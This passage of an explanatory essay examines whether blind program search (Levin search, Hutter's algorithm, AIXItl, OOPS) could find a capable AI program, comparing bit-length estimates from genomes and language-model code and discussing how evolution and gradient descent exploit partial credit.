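Computer scientists describe Levin search as optimal up to a constant factor. If some program of $L$ bits solves every instance of a problem, Levin search solves each instance in at most about $2^{L+1}$ times as many steps as that program, and this factor doesn't depend on the size of the instance. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when comparing algorithms, and by that standard no method is better.

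If a fast algorithm for the NP-complete problems exists, it is somewhere in the list of programs. Levin search would then already find solutions, where there are any, in a time that grows at a similarly modest rate, even if nobody had discovered the fast algorithm.

Nobody could wait for such a search to finish. Achille and Soatto call the factor "astronomically large", and for an algorithm of 1,000 bits it is about $10^{301}$. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "Only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite" and writes that constants beyond $2^{500}$ make no sense within this universe.

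Levin search is never much worse than trying all the answers directly, because if the answer is a string of $n$ bits, one of the programs just prints that string, and that program is only slightly longer than $n$ bits. Levin search is better only when some short program computes the answer reasonably fast.

### Hutter's algorithm

Marcus Hutter found a way to reduce the constant factor to 5. It also removes the need for a quick check, because it searches for proofs that a program is correct instead of testing the program's answers. The user supplies a program $p^*$ that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly, or a formal specification of the right answer. Given an input $x$, the algorithm runs three processes side by side:

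- A search through all proofs in a formal system gets 10% of the time. Whenever it comes to a proof that some program $p$ always gives the same output as $p^*$ and never takes longer than a time bound $t_p$, it adds $p$ and $t_p$ to a list.
- Another 10% goes to working out what these time bounds are for the input $x$, to see which program on the list has the lowest one.
- The remaining 80% goes to running that program, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, switching to a better program if one has turned up. The first to finish supplies the answer.

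Hutter proves that for every program $p$ with such a proof,

$$\text{time}(x) \le 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p.$$

The middle term pays for computing the time bound itself. This is usually a small job, since a bound such as $2n^3$ takes only a little arithmetic. The constants are

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p) + \ell(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(\text{proof})+1} \cdot O(\ell(\text{proof})^2),$$

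where $\ell$ stands for length in bits. The exponential cost has moved into $c_p$, the time it takes to reach the proof. This is an additive constant, so the algorithm pays it only once per input, however long the program then runs.

That is a great improvement, but only for inputs far too large to run in practice. The proof has to state the program, so it is longer than the program. Suppose a 280-bit program has a proof of only 2,000 bits. Levin search needs up to $2^{281} \cdot t$ steps, while Hutter's algorithm may need more than $2^{2000}$ steps before it finds the program. Its guarantee is better than Levin search's only if the program itself runs for more than about $2^{1700}$ steps. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants.

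The algorithm also considers only provably correct programs. This is a mild restriction for well-specified problems. Manuel Blum discovered that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones, and the restriction avoids this difficulty. For vaguely specified problems, as Hutter says, the theorem doesn't help at all.

Chedid proposes a simpler variant, but it still takes time exponential in the length of the proof it needs to find, because it doesn't check proofs of $\ell$ bits until its time limit has reached $2^\ell$. Chedid's analysis appears to remove the huge additive constant, but it assumes that the search ends within $t_p(x)$ steps.

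### The running cost of AIXItl

These searches look for the solution to one fixed problem. Hutter also asked what it would take to find a program that acts well in an unknown environment. His ideal agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) constructs a version with limits on time and program length, now known as AIXItl.

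AIXItl chooses among policies, which are programs that take in everything observed so far and output an action and an estimate of the reward they will earn. Without a check on these estimates, a bad policy with an inflated estimate would always win. AIXItl therefore first goes through all strings of up to a fixed length $\ell_P$ and keeps those that prove that some policy never overestimates its reward. It drops policies longer than $\ell$ bits. In every cycle, it then runs each remaining policy for at most $t$ steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

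AIXItl runs its setup once, in time of order $\ell_P^2 \cdot 2^{\ell_P}$. Each cycle then takes time of order $2^{\ell} \cdot t$. With policies of up to 40 bits and $2^{20}$ steps each, a single action takes about $2^{60}$ steps, or about a second on the machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second. With policies of up to 280 bits and the same number of steps each, every action would use up the whole budget of $2^{300}$ steps. Levin search takes a similar amount of time, but only once per problem rather than for every action.

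In return, AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee doesn't cover policies that act well but lack such a proof. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a later account, says the best result one could hope for is an agent that runs in time $t$ and is at least as intelligent as every program that runs in time $t$, but that such an agent may not exist. Hutter thought a direct implementation of AIXItl might succeed in toy environments, but that removing the factor $2^\ell$ without losing generality would probably be very difficult.

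### Reusing earlier solutions

The most practical way to shrink the factor is to reuse code from earlier tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) does this by working through a series of tasks and saving every program that solves one. Later programs can call the saved code or edit a copy of it. They can also change the probabilities the search uses to generate the rest of their own instructions.

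For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on extensions of the most recent successful program and half on fresh programs. It tests fresh programs on all the tasks so far, but extensions only on the new one. An extended program reaches its added instructions only after it runs out of old ones, which never happens on the earlier tasks, so it still solves them. As in Levin search, the time limit doubles until a program works.

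Schmidhuber shows that OOPS finds a program that has probability $P$ and takes $k$ steps within about $8k/P$ steps. One factor of two comes from splitting the time between extensions and fresh programs, another from doubling the time limit, and a third from restoring the computer's memory after each test. The gain comes from a higher $P$, since even a long program can have a high probability if most of it consists of calls to saved code.

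Schmidhuber tried this on an ordinary computer from about 2002, with a language of 73 instructions. The first 30 tasks were to write $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos, for $n$ up to 30. Up to the fifth task, the search kept extending its old program, which became long and clumsy. At the sixth, it found a new five-instruction program that called itself and also solved all the remaining tasks. The search had taken about 0.3 days.

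The next 30 tasks were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. After about three days, OOPS found a program of ten instructions that solves the puzzle for any number of disks, and it went on to solve the 30-disk case, which takes more than a billion moves. OOPS solved all 60 tasks in four days and tested 94 billion program beginnings in that time. Planning software of the time, which searched through moves instead of programs, tended to fail beyond 15 disks.

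Without the easier tasks, the system had not got past three disks in a week. The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, and the other seven build the new procedure. That boost raised the probability of finding a solution from $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ to $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$, or from one in $2^{44}$ to one in $2^{33}$, a gain of about 11 bits from the earlier tasks. More generally, Achille and Soatto prove that past data can speed up a universal solver by at most a factor of $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of bits of information that the data share with the solution.

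Schmidhuber's choice of language also helped. He supplied instructions for moving a disk and for swapping pegs, and raised the starting probabilities of several useful instructions by hand. He calculated that if the language had contained only the seven instructions in the main part of the Hanoi program, that part would have had a probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, about one in $2^{20}$, even without training on easier tasks. Knowing which instructions to include would thus have been worth 24 bits, more than twice as much as the training.

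Other successes are on a similar scale. cybertronai's *levin-count-inputs* describes an earlier problem of Schmidhuber's in which Levin search had to find, from only three examples, a program that counts the ones in a 100-bit input.

Recent systems that reach longer programs do so by making the search less blind. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, reports a program of 74.5 bits that generates the first 500 terms of a famously chaotic sequence, the centre column of the cellular automaton Rule 30. Going through every program of that length at a billion per second would take more than 800,000 years. Silva's system instead works out parts of its programs from the sequence itself, and gives up coverage in exchange, as it misses programs that don't fit the forms it can build. It found programs for 2,383 of 3,914 sequences, although many of these were duplicates, and of the 2,095 distinct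 ones it solved 606. (Silva also proves a lower bound on the cost of searches that see only a candidate's score.)

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the rule of weighing work against probability outside program search, to the reasoning steps of a language model. The model gives each possible next step a probability, and the search always continues the partial solution with the lowest ratio of work so far to probability.

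Schmidhuber also estimated that a machine with the mass of the Sun, running OOPS at Bremermann's limit, might in one minute find an additional 200 bits of program that run for $10^{20}$ steps. Finding an additional 300 bits instead would take the same machine about $3 \times 10^{21}$ years.

These figures limit how much new code each task can require, but the total code across many tasks can be far longer. If each of a thousand tasks needs 40 new bits and $2^{20}$ steps, their solutions total 40,000 bits, and OOPS can find them all in roughly $2^{73}$ steps. Levin search for all 40,000 bits at once would take about $2^{40{,}021}$ steps. But someone has to supply the thousand tasks in a workable order. OOPS saves code only when it solves a task, so if it gets only the last and hardest one, it has no saved code to build on.

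## How long is the shortest capable algorithm?

Blind search can cover programs of about 280 bits, or perhaps 500 with quantum computers and nearly perfect hardware. That helps only if some capable program is that short, where "capable" means roughly able to do, or learn to do, most of what people do. Nobody knows how long the shortest such program is, and a proof is unlikely because no algorithm can establish lower bounds on program length above some fixed limit. But the DNA that builds a human being and the software behind large language models already work, so the length of either one gives an upper bound, though a shorter program might do as well.

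### The human genome

DNA is a chain of four kinds of bases, so each base takes two bits. Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, counts about 3.1 billion bases in one copy of the human genome, or 6.2 billion bits. People carry two copies, but the second is so similar to the first that it adds little information. The best general compression programs shrink one copy by only about a quarter, to some 4.6 billion bits.

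Much of human DNA may do nothing. Only about 1% of it codes for proteins. Some of the rest controls when cells make those proteins, and 50 to 60% of the DNA consists of repeated sequences, many of them left behind by DNA that copies itself. Dynomight therefore asks how short someone could make the DNA and still get the same person, and guesses that 2% to 25% of it would be enough. He converts this to between 480 million and 6 billion bits, but he counts the two bits per base twice. The correct range is 240 million to 3 billion bits.

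Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much of the genome is useful. Removing a harmful copying error from the population takes, on average, one death. Mammals miscopy about one base in $10^8$ per generation, and selection removes very roughly half of each generation. At these rates, selection can protect only about $10^8$ bases from decay. At two bits per base, that is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

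Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it gave a different answer. In another programmer's version, the amount of DNA that selection could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would leave room for the entire genome. Yudkowsky asked readers not to cite the calculation. A later summary on the forum LessWrong says that some limit of this kind is still probable but that the derivation can no longer be trusted. The 25-megabyte figure therefore has no argument supporting it, though it may be about right.

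The genome also needs a living cell to read it, much as a Python program needs an interpreter, and it relies on chemistry for a lot of the work, such as folding each protein into shape. Its length therefore omits some of the information needed. That missing information is probably modest compared with billions of bits, since the genome contains instructions for nearly all of the cell's parts, but it might exceed an estimate of a few thousand bits.

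### What separates humans from chimpanzees

Most of the genome builds livers, bones and so on, so several people have tried to isolate the part that matters for intelligence by comparing humans with chimpanzees. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, a textbook chapter by the physicist Michael Nielsen on LibreTexts, starts from about 125 million bases that differ between the two genomes, or 250 million bits. For the sake of argument, Nielsen assigns half of these to the brain, which gives 125 million bits.

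This is less than one 500-millionth of the roughly 70 quadrillion bits needed to describe the brain in full, with ten numbers for each of its 100 trillion connections. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections. It has to specify rules by which a brain grows and learns, and those rules are the natural candidate for a short capable program.

The mathematician Warren D. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, estimates a far smaller number, 2.4 million bits for a whole human in his smaller model. He reasons that the genome acts only through the network of chemical reactions in the cell, and that this network takes fewer bits to describe than the DNA. The model has 33,000 kinds of chemical (23,000 proteins, one per gene, and 10,000 others). He assumes that the rate at which each chemical accumulates depends on two others, on average. Listing these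 dependencies takes 0.66 million bits. Their strengths take 48 bits per chemical, or 1.58 million bits in all, and the starting concentrations take another 0.16 million.

Smith then keeps only 2% of this, because human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98% similar. That leaves 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes. His larger model also counts the pieces into which cells cut their RNA, the working copies of genes, and comes to 81 kilobytes, or about 650,000 bits. He allows a factor of four either way. (His own formula puts the list of connections at 0.96 million bits rather than 0.66 million, but a slip of that size disappears inside such a margin.)

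The division by 50 is the weakest step because it treats the difference between two genomes as a program, when it is closer to an edit. A short edit can turn a mediocre program into an excellent one, but a searcher who starts from nothing also has to find the mediocre program, in this case the ape's. Smith accepts that the answer depends on which animal one calls unintelligent. With a mouse as the baseline, at 70 to 90% similarity, his figures grow by a factor of 5 to 15, and with no baseline they return to 2.4 million and 32.4 million.

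He also tries a cruder method. About 40 million mutations separate the two species. If 2% of them fall in useful DNA and each takes ten bits to describe, the difference comes to 8 million bits. He halves this once or twice by leaving out changes on the chimpanzee side and changes outside the coding regions. Estimates of the same difference range from 48,000 bits (6 kilobytes) to 125 million bits, so the 6-kilobyte figure should probably be quoted with that range.

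### Language models

For a language model, we can measure the length of the training code or of the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. These lengths differ enormously.

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of plain Python. The file prepares the text, defines the network, calculates the gradients, adjusts the weights and generates new text. The model learns from 32,000 first names, and after about a minute on a laptop it produces new ones such as "kamon" and "karai". At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, 200 lines come to 64,000 bits. Compression might reduce that to 20,000.

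Karpathy writes that "everything else is just efficiency". Commercial models train on trillions of tokens (short pieces of text) and have hundreds of billions of weights, while his has 4,192, but he says that none of the changes alters the core algorithm. He also says that the changes make the algorithm work at scale, and that a wrong setting can waste millions of dollars of computing. A practical program is therefore longer. Simon Willison's *nanochat* describes another of Karpathy's projects, which uses around 8,000 lines of code, or 2.6 million bits, to produce a simple chatbot with 561 million weights for about $100. That count excludes PyTorch, a large software library that the project relies on.

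The programmer John Carmack told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2022 that the code for artificial general intelligence would likely take tens of thousands of lines, not millions. That would be roughly 3 million to 30 million bits.

A model with 300 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 4.8 trillion bits. Engineers often store weights in four bits instead, which works nearly as well, so the 16-bit version is clearly larger than it needs to be. A program can also specify the weights indirectly, by including the training code, training data and random seed needed to repeat the training. This saves space for Karpathy's toy model. His script trains on one name per step for 1,000 steps, so it uses about 33,000 bits of data. The data and code together take about 100,000 bits, compared with 268,000 for the weights as Python stores them. For a large model, the indirect description probably takes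 more space than the weights, since each trillion tokens of training data can add as many as 17 trillion bits before compression.

| What it measures | Bits | Method | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome, one copy | 6.2 billion | Two bits per base | Includes DNA that may do nothing; leaves out the cell and all experience |
| Shortest DNA for a human (Dynomight) | 240 million to 3 billion | 2 to 25% of both copies, corrected | A guess |
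| Useful human DNA (Yudkowsky) | 200 million | Selection against copying errors | Simulations disagreed, and he withdrew it |
| Human–chimpanzee brain difference (Nielsen) | 125 million | Half of the differing bases | The half is arbitrary; leaves out everything the species share |
| The same difference (Smith, from mutations) | 2 to 8 million | Ten bits per useful mutation | Assumes that 98% of mutations do nothing |
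| The same difference (Smith, from cell chemistry) | 48,000 or 650,000 | 2% of the reaction network | Treats an edit as a program |
| Toy training code (Karpathy) | 64,000 | 200 lines | Leaves out Python, the data and what makes training work at scale |
| Chatbot code (Willison) | 2.6 million | 8,000 lines | Leaves out PyTorch and the data |
| Weights of a large model | 4.8 trillion | 300 billion weights at 16 bits | Many bits are redundant; leaves out the code that runs them |

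The smallest estimate in the table, 48,000 bits, is 160 times the 300-bit limit. A blind search for one particular string of that length would take up to $2^{48{,}000}$ tries, or up to $2^{12{,}000}$ at the bottom of Smith's margin. The search would be shorter if many different strings worked. But for it to succeed within $2^{300}$ tries, all but 300 of the 48,000 bits would in effect have to be free to take any value, and 48,000 bits would then overestimate the algorithm's length.

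### A short program that finds a capable one

Everything in the table is the length of something that people or cells can run in a reasonable time. Kolmogorov complexity ignores time, and without that constraint a capable program may have a very short description indeed:

1. Define a test of intelligence.
2. Run every program up to some enormous length for some enormous number of steps, and give each one the test.
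3. Output the program with the highest score.

If any program within those limits is capable and the test is good, the output will be capable too. Raising the limits barely lengthens the recipe, because a number like $2^{2^{20}}$ takes only a few characters to write. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most the length of the recipe plus a small constant.

The test need not be long either. One well-known proposal scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. The exact score is uncomputable, but a program can approximate it by generating environments at random, and researchers have built such a test using random Brainfuck programs. AIXItl, the agent that chooses among all policies up to a fixed length, is a similar recipe. It would fit on a page of ordinary code, or in 300 lines at most, which is roughly 16,000 to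 100,000 bits.

A terser language would shrink this a lot. The interpreter for Tromp's binary lambda calculus takes 650 bytes (5,200 bits) in the C version on IOCCC, but only 232 bits in the language itself. Besides an interpreter, the recipe needs code to count steps and cut programs off, go through all the candidates, and run the test. Something like 1,000 bits seems a fair guess, and a clever programmer might do better. Smith, who designed a "universally intelligent" program of this type, concedes that it would take a very long time to do anything interesting.

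The recipe is short only because it leaves the whole search to be done when it runs, and that search takes far too long. If the shortest capable program has 48,000 bits and the test takes $2^{94}$ operations, the earlier estimate for simulating one human lifetime, the recipe needs up to about $2^{48{,}095}$ steps to find the program, just as Levin search would.

Searching for the recipe instead of the program doesn't help either. A blind search might well find a 280-bit recipe if one existed, but it would have to run the recipe for those $2^{48{,}095}$ steps to tell whether it was any good. Hutter points out a similar case, in which the naive schedule that gives program $k$ one step in $2^k$ has Levin search itself on its list and so is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor. In practice, that factor is far too large for the schedule to be useful.

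Levin complexity gives a fairer measure because it adds the logarithm of the running time. Writing the 48,000-bit program out directly takes about $2^{16}$ steps, for a score of 48,016. The recipe scores

$$1{,}000 + \log_2 2^{48{,}095} = 49{,}095,$$

which is worse. The search always puts back the bits that the short description saved, and then adds its own length on top. The only way to get a low score is for a short, fast capable program to exist in the first place.

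Length alone can't serve as a substitute, because it barely constrains running time. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus*, the largest finite output of an $n$-bit program in Tromp's language grows faster than any computable function of $n$. Producing such an output takes at least a comparable amount of time.

The code for language models scores much better on the same measure. The largest training runs of 2025 took about $2^{96}$ elementary operations, so if the searcher is given the training data, the running time adds only 96 bits to the length of the code. Karpathy's plain Python would be vastly slower than commercial software, but even a millionfold slowdown would add only 20 more bits. By this standard he is right to treat efficiency as a detail. The training data do matter, however, and whether a searcher is given them depends on the environment.

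### The dispute over a simple core

Whether a program much shorter than these could work depends on what intelligence consists of. Some researchers expect it to be based on a simple, general learning algorithm, while others expect it to be a large collection of specialized methods with no simple algorithm behind them.

Nielsen leans towards a simple algorithm. He notes that the movements of planets, comets and tides looked hopelessly varied before Newton explained them all with one law of gravitation. His best evidence from the brain is an experiment that Mriganka Sur's team reported in 2000. They rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. It then developed groups of neurons tuned to particular orientations, laid out in a map like the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly. In simple tests, the ferrets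 learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. The same tissue can apparently develop to process either sound or sight, depending on its input.

Nielsen calls this evidence limited, and it is, because the tests measured only very crude vision and both regions are cortex. Language models are stronger evidence. Karpathy's 200 lines contain nothing specific to names, and the same procedure at a larger scale learns grammar, programming and chemistry from text without separate code for each.

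Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took the opposite view. In his "society of mind" theory, intelligence comes from many simple processes that work in different ways. As he put it, "The trick is that there is no trick." He pointed to the brain's hundreds of distinct regions, which have different structures and jobs. Traits that appear in every human culture, such as music, pronouns and swearing, also suggest a good deal of specialised wiring. Nielsen replies that different regions could still follow from shared principles, as comets and tides do, and that nobody has shown otherwise.

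The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen draws on language models in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, but his view is closer to Minsky's. He thinks all intelligence is search over Turing machines, which here means programs. On this view, learning means searching through more and longer programs and keeping the ones that work on particular problems. He sees no master algorithm beyond this search, only "a tremendous number of special cases" that a brain or a network has stored and can recombine.

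Branwen gives two main pieces of evidence. One can typically extract a small neural network from a large one that does a single task equally well, as one would expect if the large network were a collection of small ones. And nobody has found an "IQ gland", a spot in the brain where damage wipes out general reasoning and nothing else. His interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, objected that his clever friends seem to have more general ability, not a longer list of tricks. Branwen answered that they have more computing power for the search. He said that a new graphics chip trains much smarter networks than an old one, but doesn't contain any algorithm that the old one lacks.

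Patel also asked why, if intelligence is only search, it took so long to evolve. Branwen answered that genes can encode a small program directly, which is better than learning it slowly and unreliably, and that a general learner is worth having only for long-lived animals in changing surroundings.

Neither piece of evidence is decisive. A general learning rule operating throughout the cortex would also leave no single spot to damage, and a small network that copies one skill doesn't show that the large one shares nothing between its skills. But the two camps disagree less than it seems, because they are mostly describing different things. Branwen's special cases are the results of a search, and correspond to the trillions of bits in the weights. The procedure that finds them can still be short. Branwen denies that it is clever, and his account almost requires it to be simple. Minsky would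 presumably have disputed that even a short procedure could find them, and the success of language models counts against him on that point.

A theorem limits how far a short learner can go. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors that see a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. He counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor $p$, one can build a sequence that always does the opposite of what $p$ expects:

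$$x_{k+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \dots x_k).$$

A program for this sequence needs only a copy of $p$ and an instruction to flip each guess, so it is longer than $p$ by a constant. Every predictor therefore guesses wrong every time on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of about $n$ or more, even with unlimited data and computing time.

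The theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, but a short core could still match a human, which is a much weaker demand. A 300-bit predictor must fail on some sequence that a program of little more than 300 bits can generate, but that sequence is built to defeat it, and the world need not contain any such sequence. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences of arbitrarily high complexity, such as any string that repeats forever. The theorem applies to people too, if a program can in principle simulate them, yet they are capable.

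### Could the core fit in 300 bits?

Three hundred bits is very little room. In binary lambda calculus, the interpreter alone would leave 68 bits for everything else. Ordinary programming languages are wordier, but even allowing for that, the known short programs in them are far longer than 300 bits. Smith lists a prize-winning program that only plays chess and takes 1,683 bytes after compression, or about 13,500 bits. Karpathy's training code would still need about 2,900 bits if it shrank by a factor of 22, as Tromp's interpreter did when it was rewritten from C into its own language. That factor is generous, because an interpreter written in its own language is about the most favourable case one could choose.

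A program under 300 bits that works in a practical amount of time therefore looks very unlikely, unless the language is designed around the answer. A bare learning algorithm of a few thousand bits is more plausible, though nobody has written one that short. The recipe that tests all programs has the best chance of fitting under 300 bits, but it would take too much computation for any searcher to run.

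## How do evolution and machine learning find programs longer than 300 bits?

Evolution and machine learning both get information from candidates that fail. Suppose the goal is one particular string of 300 bits. A searcher who learns only whether each guess is right needs up to $2^{300}$ guesses. If each guess is also scored by the number of bits it has right, the searcher can start with any string and flip its bits one by one, keeping only the flips that raise the score. This takes at most about 300 tries. Flipping bits at random, as mutations do, wastes many tries on bits that are already right, but it still succeeds after about 1,700 tries on average.

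In the blind search every extra bit doubles the work, while in the scored search it adds one try. Most real problems lie somewhere between, because several parts have to be right together before anything improves. Silva gives a formula for one such family. The target has $k$ bits in blocks of $\kappa$, and the score is the number of blocks that are right, counting from the left and stopping at the first block with an error. For a random target, the best possible searcher needs on average

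$$1 + \frac{k}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{2^{\kappa} - 1}{2}$$

tries. For a target of 300 bits, the formula gives these numbers:

| Bits in each block | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 151 |
| 10 | 15,346 |
| 20 | 7.9 million |
| 60 | $2.9 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 300 | $10^{90}$ |

The string is equally long in every row. The cost depends almost entirely on how many bits have to be right at once.

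### Partial credit, gradients and copying

Partial credit is common in biology. A patch of cells that can only tell light from dark already helps an animal, so an eye can evolve through many small improvements, each useful on its own.

Neural networks also get partial credit during training. A language model's score depends on the probability it gave to the correct next word, so raising that probability from 1% to 2% improves the score, even though the model would still almost always choose another word.

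Gradients greatly reduce the computation needed to find out how each of a network's $N$ weights affects its score. Trial and error would require changing the weights one at a time and running the network about $N$ times. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a gradient, finds all $N$ effects with a few times the computation of a single run. With 300 billion weights, that reduces the computation at every step by a factor of roughly $10^{11}$. A gradient describes only the effects of small changes, so following it could in principle lead to a dead end, but in large networks this has turned out to matter much less than people once feared.

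Copying also reduces the search needed. A gene of 1,000 bases holds 2,000 bits, and a single mutation can duplicate all of it. In the comments on *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky points out that the copy can then mutate until the two genes make different proteins with different functions. Because the copy starts as a working gene, selection has to find only the changes. Schmidhuber's OOPS benefits from reusing saved code for the same reason.

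### When the score gives nothing away

Without partial credit, a search guided by scores does no better than a blind one. Silva makes this precise with the coupling width. Take a candidate program with a poor score, and call the choices left open in it, such as which operation goes in which slot, its fields. A set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never affects the score but some change to all of them improves it. The coupling width $\kappa$ is the size of the largest coupled set.

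If each field can take $d$ values, there are $(d-1)^\kappa$ ways to change all the coupled fields at once. Suppose $m$ of these improve the score. Any method that learns about candidates only from their scores then needs, in the worst case, on the order of

$$\frac{(d-1)^{\kappa}}{m}$$

tries to find an improvement. Until every coupled field differs from the starting point, all the scores are identical, and the searcher learns nothing. An adversary could therefore put the good combinations wherever the searcher looks last. In Silva's system a slot can hold any of 53 operations, or nothing. Ten coupled slots with a single solution would take up to $53^{10}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$, tries.

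A searcher who knows something about the problem can rewrite it so that fewer fields are coupled. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, this knowledge saves search at a rate of at most about one bit for one bit:

$$K(R) + \log_2 S \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2(d-1)}{\log_2 d}\,K(s) - O(\log N).$$

Here $s$ is the target sequence, $N$ is its length, $R$ is the rewriting and $S$ is the worst-case number of candidates that the searcher must still score. The fraction is 0.995 when $d$ is 54, and it approaches 1 as $d$ grows. Silva calls this a conservation law. It requires all of the following:

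- The searcher sees only scores, and a score shows only whether a candidate reproduces the target exactly.
- Exactly one program generates the target, and describing that program takes as many bits as picking one candidate out of the whole search space.
- The program's control structure, and the choice of which memory registers it uses, take only $O(\log N)$ bits to describe.
- The rewriting has polynomial size. It preserves the scores, the pattern of coupling and the single improving candidate, and it doesn't make any other candidate an improvement.

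These conditions nearly describe a combination lock, which gives no credit for a partly correct guess. The law therefore has little bearing on evolution or gradient descent, which depend on partial credit. Silva notes that targets with a usable gradient are easier than the bound suggests.

The law also doesn't cover a searcher who studies the data directly. In one of Silva's examples, at each of $k$ steps a program doubles a number and then subtracts 0 or 1, depending on a hidden bit. Every wrong guess at the hidden bits scores zero, so a search that uses only scores needs at least $(2^k+1)/2$ tries on average. But a searcher can work out each hidden bit from the first number in the output with a few arithmetic operations.

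Such shortcuts don't work everywhere. One-way functions are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, every polynomial-time method nearly always fails on some family of targets, even though each target has a short, fast program. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, since modern encryption depends on them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A 1997 theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready seems to rule out any general advantage over blind search. Every search method that never tests the same candidate twice does equally well when averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidates. If all assignments are equally likely, the scores already seen contain no information about the rest, just as past coin flips contain none about the next one. A method that moves towards better scores then does no better than one that moves towards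 worse ones.

But nearly all of those assignments are patternless. There are $2^{300}$ strings of 300 bits, so even an assignment that only marks each string as pass or fail is a table with $2^{300}$ entries. By the same counting argument used for strings, at most about one in $2^{2^{300} - 1{,}000{,}000}$ of these tables has a description of a million bits or fewer. Nobody could write down a typical table or face it as a practical problem. The theorem gives patternless tables almost all the weight, so it leaves open how methods compare on the problems that people and organisms actually meet.

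A problem can have a short description and still be hard. The program that checks a cryptographic key is short, but its answers guide a search no better than a random table would. Searching by score works only if similar candidates usually get similar scores. Organisms meet this condition for physical reasons. Some changes to a gene leave its protein unchanged, because several three-letter DNA codes stand for the same amino acid, and many others alter the protein only slightly.

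### Dembski and Marks on "conservation of information"

Intelligent design advocates William Dembski and Robert Marks built an argument against evolution on similar mathematics. If blind search finds a target with probability $p$ and a better method finds it with probability $q$, they say the better method has $\log_2(q/p)$ bits of "active information". The scored search for a 300-bit string is certain to succeed, so it has about 300 bits. They then ask where the active information came from.

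Someone might find a good search method by searching for it, but Dembski and Marks show that this doesn't help. If the methods in some collection succeed with probability $p$ on average, at most a fraction $p/q$ of them can succeed with probability $q$ or more, since otherwise the average would be higher than $p$. The chance of picking such a method and then succeeding with it is about

$$\frac{p}{q} \times q = p,$$

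which is no better than blind search. Dembski and Marks conclude that the information must have been there from the start, and they attribute it to an intelligent source.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if someone draws the search method at random from a collection that is no better than blind search on average. Such a collection gives most of its weight to patternless scoring rules, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Nothing suggests that evolution was drawn this way. Organisms reproduce, vary and compete because of chemistry, and similar genomes have similar effects because of physics. It is fair to ask why the laws of physics are like that, but that question is about physics rather than the origin of species, and the theorem doesn't show that the answer has to be an intelligence.

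The argument also leaves out the information gained during a search. A player starts the 300-bit game knowing nothing about the string and learns about it from the scores. In evolution, this information comes from which organisms survive and reproduce. Evolution also has no single target string, because any genome that works well enough will do.

### How many candidates has evolution tried?

*The geologic history of primary productivity* estimates that $10^{39}$ to $10^{40}$ cells have lived on Earth, which is $2^{130}$ to $2^{133}$. Even if the higher figure were too low by a factor of 10,000, the total would be only about $2^{146}$. If every cell had carried a new random genome, life could have covered strings of about 133 bits, or 66 bases of DNA, while a typical gene has around a thousand bases.

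Real genomes are far longer, so evolution must have made heavy use of partial credit. It does so slowly. Yudkowsky gives the standard formulas in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. If a mutation gives its bearers $1+s$ times as many children as others have, in a population of $N$, then

$$\text{chance of spreading} \approx 2s, \qquad \text{generations needed} \approx \frac{2 \ln N}{s}.$$

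A mutation with a 3% advantage, which is large, still has only a 6% chance of spreading through the population. Otherwise it dies out by bad luck. If it does spread, it takes about 920 generations to reach everyone in a population of a million. At one copying error per $10^8$ bases, a population that size produces any particular mutation only once in about 100 generations, so the average wait for one that spreads is another 1,700 generations.

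Changes that are useful only together are much harder to find. If two such mutations have to arise in the same birth, they do so about once in $10^{16}$ births, or once in ten billion generations for a population of a million. One of the two can sometimes spread by chance first, which shortens the wait, but complex adaptations mostly evolve in an order that makes each step useful when it arises. Yudkowsky's example is a mutation that gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have another one. While just 1% of the population has the earlier mutation, the later one's average advantage is only 0.05%, and it has a 0.1% chance of spreading. The later mutation therefore usually spreads only after the earlier one is common.

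### How many bits can selection add in a generation?

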